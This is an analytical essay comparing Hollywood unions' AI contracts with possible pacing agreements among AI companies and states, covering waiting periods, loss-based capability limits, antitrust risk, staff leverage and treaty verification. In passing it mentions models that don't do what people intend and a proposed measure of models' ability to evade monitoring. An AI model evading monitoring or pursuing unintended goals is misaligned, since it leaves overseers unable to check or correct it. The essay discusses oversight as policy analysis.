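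Studios can also use AI abroad. Netflix used AI footage in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and the American writers' and actors' contracts generally don't apply in Argentina. It would be leakage if a studio moved an American series to a country with weaker AI rules. In this case no work moved to escape American unions, because *El Eternauta* is based on an Argentine comic and was always going to be an Argentine production.

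The same distinction applies to most outsiders. YouTube creators and small publishers were competing with unionised companies before AI contracts existed, and AI lowers their costs whether or not Hollywood limits its own use. Leakage includes only the extra work they gain because signatories limit their use of AI. That amount may be small, since the contracts let signatories use AI for so much.

Lawyers and doctors face competition from outside companies that sell directly to the public. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Many of them would never have called a doctor with their question, and others will see a doctor afterwards. Only people who ask the chatbot instead of a doctor move outside the medical boards' rules.

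### Comparing workplaces with and without unions

The economists Belloc, Burdin and Landini used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces to compare those with and without formal employee representation, such as a union or works council. Workplaces with representation were more likely to use robots and software that analyses data, including AI. This comparison is fairly close to the ideal one, which would be between workplaces that differ only in whether they have a union. Representation may make new technology easier to introduce, because staff trust the process more or receive better training. High wages may also give employers a reason to automate.

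The study shows only a correlation, its data predate ChatGPT, and most of the employee bodies in it had no AI clause to enforce. It is still a reason not to assume that unions slow technology down.

Simple comparisons between industries can mislead. Kyi and colleagues cite figures from 2024 showing that 25% of creative businesses had adopted generative AI, compared with 3.9% of businesses in general. Creative work had some of the best-known union limits on AI, but it was also work that generative AI could do, so the figures don't show that the strikes sped up adoption.

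Comparing Hollywood before and after 2023 has a similar problem. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. The writers' first AI clauses took effect that season, but the industry was also recovering from the strike, and streaming services were ordering fewer shows after years of rapid growth.

In July 2026 the guild sued over Paramount's planned $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., which it expects to reduce writers' jobs and pay, Techdirt reported. People could wrongly blame AI for another fall in employment that the merger caused, or credit the AI clauses with a recovery that came from new orders for shows.

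A better comparison would be between tasks within the same production. The writers' contract removes most of the saving from using AI for first drafts at minimum rates, but it doesn't limit AI in visual effects. If studios used AI much more for effects than for scripts, even where it performed equally well at both, the contract would be a likely reason. Researchers would need the studios' internal records to make this comparison.

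### Do the contracts remove the motive or only delay it?

Supporters of the contracts can point to the pricing rules, which remove much of the saving from AI drafts and replicas. Those rules don't depend on a studio's goodwill, and they would still apply if its rivals had better AI. They also preserve jobs in which people learn the trade, so studios will still have experienced writers if AI turns out to be less useful than expected.

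Sceptics can answer that a replica still saves the studio a day's filming. A writer is paid for weeks of work, while AI can produce a draft in minutes, and a studio in a hurry may care more about saving time than money. The contracts also protect people's pay only if studios keep hiring them. McClatchy cut its reporters without having to show that AI could do their jobs.

The sceptics have the better argument about newspapers, where signatories compete with publishers that accepted no limits and the business was already shrinking. In film and television, the pricing rules do restrain the use of AI for now, because a few studios still finance many of the most expensive productions and can't easily make them without union writers and actors. That restraint will weaken if AI lets a small company make something that audiences like as much.

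The next round of Hollywood bargaining, in 2030, should offer some evidence. If studios fight hard to remove the pricing rules, the rules have probably limited their use of AI. Studios would have little reason to use their bargaining power this way if AI scripts and replicas had not turned out to be very useful to them.

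## Could similar agreements restrain AI companies and states?

AI companies and states can get into a race much like the writers'. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They expect progress to speed up once AI can do AI research, and fear that it could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, but reduces the danger only a little because its rivals keep going.

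### Conditions that helped the guilds

Six conditions helped Hollywood's guilds win limits on AI. AI companies and states meet only some of them.

| What helped the guilds | AI companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| One body bargained for the main employers | A handful of American companies lead, with Chinese ones close behind | The United States and China matter most |
| Members could withhold something scarce | Companies have little to withhold from one another, but their staff do | Each can withhold chips, trade or its own restraint |
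| Others could see the finished work | Companies train and test models in private | Data centres are visible, but their computations are not |
| Both sides accepted an arbitrator | They have no arbitrator | Neither has to accept a court's ruling |
| Labour law sheltered the contract | An agreement to slow down invites an antitrust suit | Governments can make their own agreements lawful |
| Talks reopened every three or four years | Limits might need revising every few months | Treaties usually take years to change |

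The biggest difference is that AI companies have no equivalent of a strike. Writers bargain with studios, which eventually run out of scripts if the writers strike. If AI companies agreed to slow down and one cheated, the others could do little except speed up too, although some rent computing power to rivals and could cut it off at a cost to themselves. An agreement among AI companies is therefore more like the hundred writers' promise to one another than a contract with an employer, and it needs an outside party to enforce it.

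### What the companies have offered

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is for each company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

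Resident evaluators would see more than any union discussed here has been allowed to. But they can only report what they find, whereas an arbitrator can order a company to stop.

Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is therefore more like a newspaper's own AI principles than a union contract.

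Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

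The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

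A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
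| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in the first two estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

These estimates are very uncertain, and because they come from the same model, their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The explanation behind them is plausible, though. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures would gain that much time.

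Critics wanted far more than Amodei offered. Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate.

The figure of two to three days doesn't count what Anthropic achieves with the extra time. If better security stops somebody from stealing the model, the delay was worthwhile even though dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. As a way to slow the whole race, however, the delay is weak in the same way as one writer's decision to abstain from using AI. It sets back Anthropic's own next model by six weeks but dangerous AI by only a few days.

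### A limit on one number

Also on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed agreed limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes, an education researcher commenting on the proposal, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, but the proposal depends heavily on who judges the safeguards and what happens to a company that goes ahead anyway.

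It also depends on the measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of writing. A lower figure, also called a lower loss, means better predictions. Each company would promise not to go below a common figure until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

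Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes them.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, when it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored lower on Anthropic's combined measure of ability (137, against 149 for o3).

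A company could also change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to put more effort into the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend.

The film actors' contract has the opposite weakness from a limit on loss. A company would know exactly how to satisfy the limit, but the contract's test for synthetic performers is so vague that nobody knows what would satisfy it. Kaplan would add measures of finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. That would make cheating harder, since a company would have to distort several results, but it would also give companies more to dispute. Resident evaluators would help more than another measure,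 because they could see how the company produced its figures.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), and allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals the day the essay appeared.

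The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, so Anthropic's delay is legally safe, but a promise by four rivals to delay together may violate antitrust law. The labour exemption that protects the guilds doesn't cover these companies. The danger of racing may not be a defence either, since the Supreme Court wouldn't let engineers argue that competition was bad for safety.

The suit still looks difficult to win on these facts, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and executives who praise an essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything. If the companies made a pact more precise and binding, it would be more useful but also easier to attack in court.

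Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Congress could also impose the same limit on every company, which would remove that problem and bind any company that refused to join. California's doctors used legislation in this way to limit insurers.

### What AI staff can withhold

AI researchers are scarce, expensive and hard to replace quickly, so they resemble screenwriters more than their employers do. They have used this bargaining power a few times.

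In 2018 Google employees won limits on the company's military AI work without a union or a strike. Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that it stop, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

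But they had no contract. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the Pentagon's work, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. By then protest had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

Some staff at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, tried to get more lasting power. About 200 signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end military work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that around 300 in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. British law can force an employer to recognise a union that has enough support, but it then requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so DeepMind could refuse to discuss its customers or the speed of its research. American law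 has a similar gap, because management can probably decide alone which models to build.

AI staff made their most effective threat to get a chief executive reinstated, not to restrain their company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. The threat worked because almost everyone joined it, the demand was clear and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price. If they had threatened to leave unless OpenAI slowed down, they would have been acting against their financial interest, because a slower company might not have kept that price.

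*Pacing the Frontier* had nearly twice as many signatories, but they only asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research, and they made no threats. People give up little by signing such a request, which helps explain why so many signed and why its force is limited.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, issued an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that these companies need talented people to race one another, and that staff who stay for the sake of safety also improve their employers' reputations.

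The argument for safety staff staying at an AI company is that the company would otherwise fill their jobs, perhaps with people who care less about safety. Safety staff can notice a dangerous result before anyone else, delay a release or warn the public. Amodei once made this argument by imagining that everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, and that people who ignored the refusal built it instead. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) lists his words among statements that could make people think resistance is hopeless.

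Which side is right probably depends on how many researchers would leave. One departing safety researcher changes little and gives up any influence over the company, but several hundred leaving at once could delay its next model. Even so, people who leave for good can't bargain afterwards, whereas strikers can offer to return in exchange for concessions. A public pledge by most of a company's researchers to stop work if the company crossed a stated limit would be much closer to what the guilds did.

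Researchers may not have long to try this. According to the employees' statement, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Once AI can do most of the work, a researchers' strike will be little threat to a laboratory, as the printers' strike was to the Daily News.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

A profession can also restrain itself through a shared norm. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria able to spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. Scientists appear to have observed the pause almost everywhere.

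About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists should not do the most dangerous experiments yet.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into rules for research at institutions that took its money. A university could lose its funding if its scientists broke the rules, so the norm became enforceable within about two years. The NIH then repeatedly relaxed the rules as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

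In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, still broke the rules while racing others to copy the insulin gene. They used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then later destroyed the material and began again with an approved version. The breach suggests that even a respected norm needed a funder's backing.

AI companies pay for their own research, and no single funder could cut off their funding. The biologists were also giving up only a few months of experiments, at a time when the industry that grew out of that research had barely begun. AI companies have investors who expect a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

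Mathematicians tried to set a norm for AI companies on September 11, 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that the companies were harming the subject by using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

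The companies kept solving famous problems that autumn. The biologists at Asilomar had restricted their own experiments, but the mathematicians were asking others to stop and had little they could withhold from them. Anyone may work on an open problem, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, so a company doesn't need a mathematician's approval to show that a result is correct. Mathematicians do control jobs, prizes and places in journals, and could refuse credit for an AI proof until its authors explain it. That might change what companies publish, but it probably wouldn't slow model development.

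### Why threatened groups fail to unite

Park and Tegmark built a mathematical model of why people who stand to lose from AI don't resist it together. AI harms some of them now, such as artists and writers, and others later. Those who expect to be safe for a while see little reason to help, and by the time AI reaches them, their potential allies may already have lost.

The model starts with two movements. One wants to limit AI to uses that assist people, and is split into *m* parts. The other wants to let AI replace people, is split into *n* parts, and has *s* times the total strength of the first. They fight a series of battles, each between one part of the first movement and one part of the second. The first movement wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*), so its chances fall as it splits into more parts.

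Each battle moves the front line by one part. The first movement wins the conflict if it gets *n* victories ahead, and loses if it falls *m* behind. Writing *x* for *sm*/*n*, its overall chance of winning is (1 − *x*^*m*)/(1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)), except when *x* is exactly 1. With ten opposing parts, the formula gives these results:

| The movement is | Opponents equally strong (*s* = 1) | Opponents four times as strong (*s* = 4) |
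|---|---|---|
| United | 90% | 60% |
| In two parts | 96% | 39% |
| In five parts | 97% | 0.1% |

Unity helps a movement enormously against strong opponents but slightly hurts it against equal ones, because a united movement can lose everything in a single battle. Park and Tegmark assume the opponents are strong, citing the AI industry's money and steadily improving models.

Next, each member decides whether to unite. Uniting costs the member *c* now, and victory brings a benefit of *b* in every later period. At a discount rate of *r*, these benefits are worth *b*/(*e*^*r* − 1) today. The member agrees to unite if this value, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, exceeds *c*. In the example with strong opponents, going from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, so a member to whom victory is worth 100 agrees at any cost below 21.

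Members may refuse for five reasons:

- They care little about the future (a high *r*).
- They underestimate what they would lose if AI replaced them (a low *b*).
- They expect to benefit from AI (a negative *b*).
- They think the opponents are so strong that unity is hopeless.
- They think the opponents are so weak that unity is unnecessary.

Many writers in the Gotham survey fit the third description, and they may well be right about their own interests. Park and Tegmark call such people "collaborationist", a label that implies disagreeing about AI is a kind of betrayal.

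An even more important assumption is that the members unite only if all of them agree, so one refusal keeps everybody divided. This rule also removes the problem Olson described, because nobody can stay out and still enjoy what the others achieve. In this model, patient, well-informed people who want the same thing will unite if the burden of doing so is small enough. Real unions let a majority bind everyone in the workplace, so one person can neither block the agreement nor stay out of it.

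Park and Tegmark cite remarks by AI executives and past corporate campaigns, such as the packaging industry's funding of an anti-litter group, as evidence for the model. They chose these examples to fit the model, so the examples don't test it. The model's most useful prediction for AI staff is that programmers will support illustrators only if they expect AI to affect their own jobs soon.

### What replaces the arbitrator between states

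Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Neither could take the other to binding arbitration.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to count them and watch their destruction. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

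The factory at Votkinsk also made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Inspectors were allowed to use an X-ray machine that showed just enough of a sealed canister to tell the two apart, so the Soviet Union could prove it was complying without revealing the whole design.

Inspectors could establish facts, but disputes about what the facts meant went to a commission where the two governments talked. As a last resort, either government could leave the treaty and build the banned missiles again. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the commission settled nothing, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned kind. This is the same problem of coverage that the guilds have,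 on a larger scale.

So inspection and the threat of retaliation took the arbitrator's place. They worked well for more than a decade, partly because a missile is a large object and a few hidden ones would not have decided a war. An AI treaty would have neither advantage. Inspectors could find big data centres and count their chips, but the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Inspectors would need an equivalent of the X-ray machine at Votkinsk that could show what kind of work the chips were doing without exposing the company's code. Researchers have proposed such methods, but no treaty has yet relied on one.

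Retaliation may also come too late. A country that discovered a rival's hidden missiles had time to build its own. But if AI speeds up AI development, a country that cheats for six months could gain a lead that its rival never closes.

### Can guild restraint grow?

The argument against relying on similar agreements is that AI companies and states could do much greater harm. Hollywood's contracts mostly let studios use AI if they pay for it, which is a sensible way to protect writers' fees. A studio that breaks its contract can pay the writer afterwards, but no payment would undo the release of a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. Companies outside the agreement can also do more harm in AI than in film. A company that makes films without union actors takes some of the studios' audience, while one that builds a dangerous AI system endangers people everywhere, including in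 countries that chose not to build one.

The pace of AI development makes this worse. The dispute at Politico took 21 months, long enough for several generations of AI models. The guilds could also rely on employers needing their members for years, but AI researchers can't assume the same.

But some parts of the guild agreements don't depend on those conditions. AI companies could adopt the fixed timetable for notice and bargaining in the actors' contract. The duty to give notice also works with secret products if evaluators inside the company can tell when it hasn't given notice. The rule on AI drafts removes the saving from using them instead of forbidding them, and in this it resembles Amodei's waiting period. A company may still build a better model, but for a while it can't use that model to get further ahead.

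The penalty for breaking such a rule could be a delay instead of a fine. Suppose a company that ignores a 60-day wait gains 60 days on its rivals, and evaluators catch it half the time. An order that set the company back by more than 120 days would make cheating lose time on average. If evaluators caught four out of five violations, a delay of more than 75 days would be enough. Resident evaluators can therefore do a lot to deter cheating even though they can't punish anyone.

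An outside authority would have to order AI companies to hold back. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block a company from training or using a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees but expects bitter arguments over individual decisions. If the government had this power, American companies could hold back without trusting one another. The power would not extend to companies in China, so restraining them would require a treaty that both countries wanted to keep.
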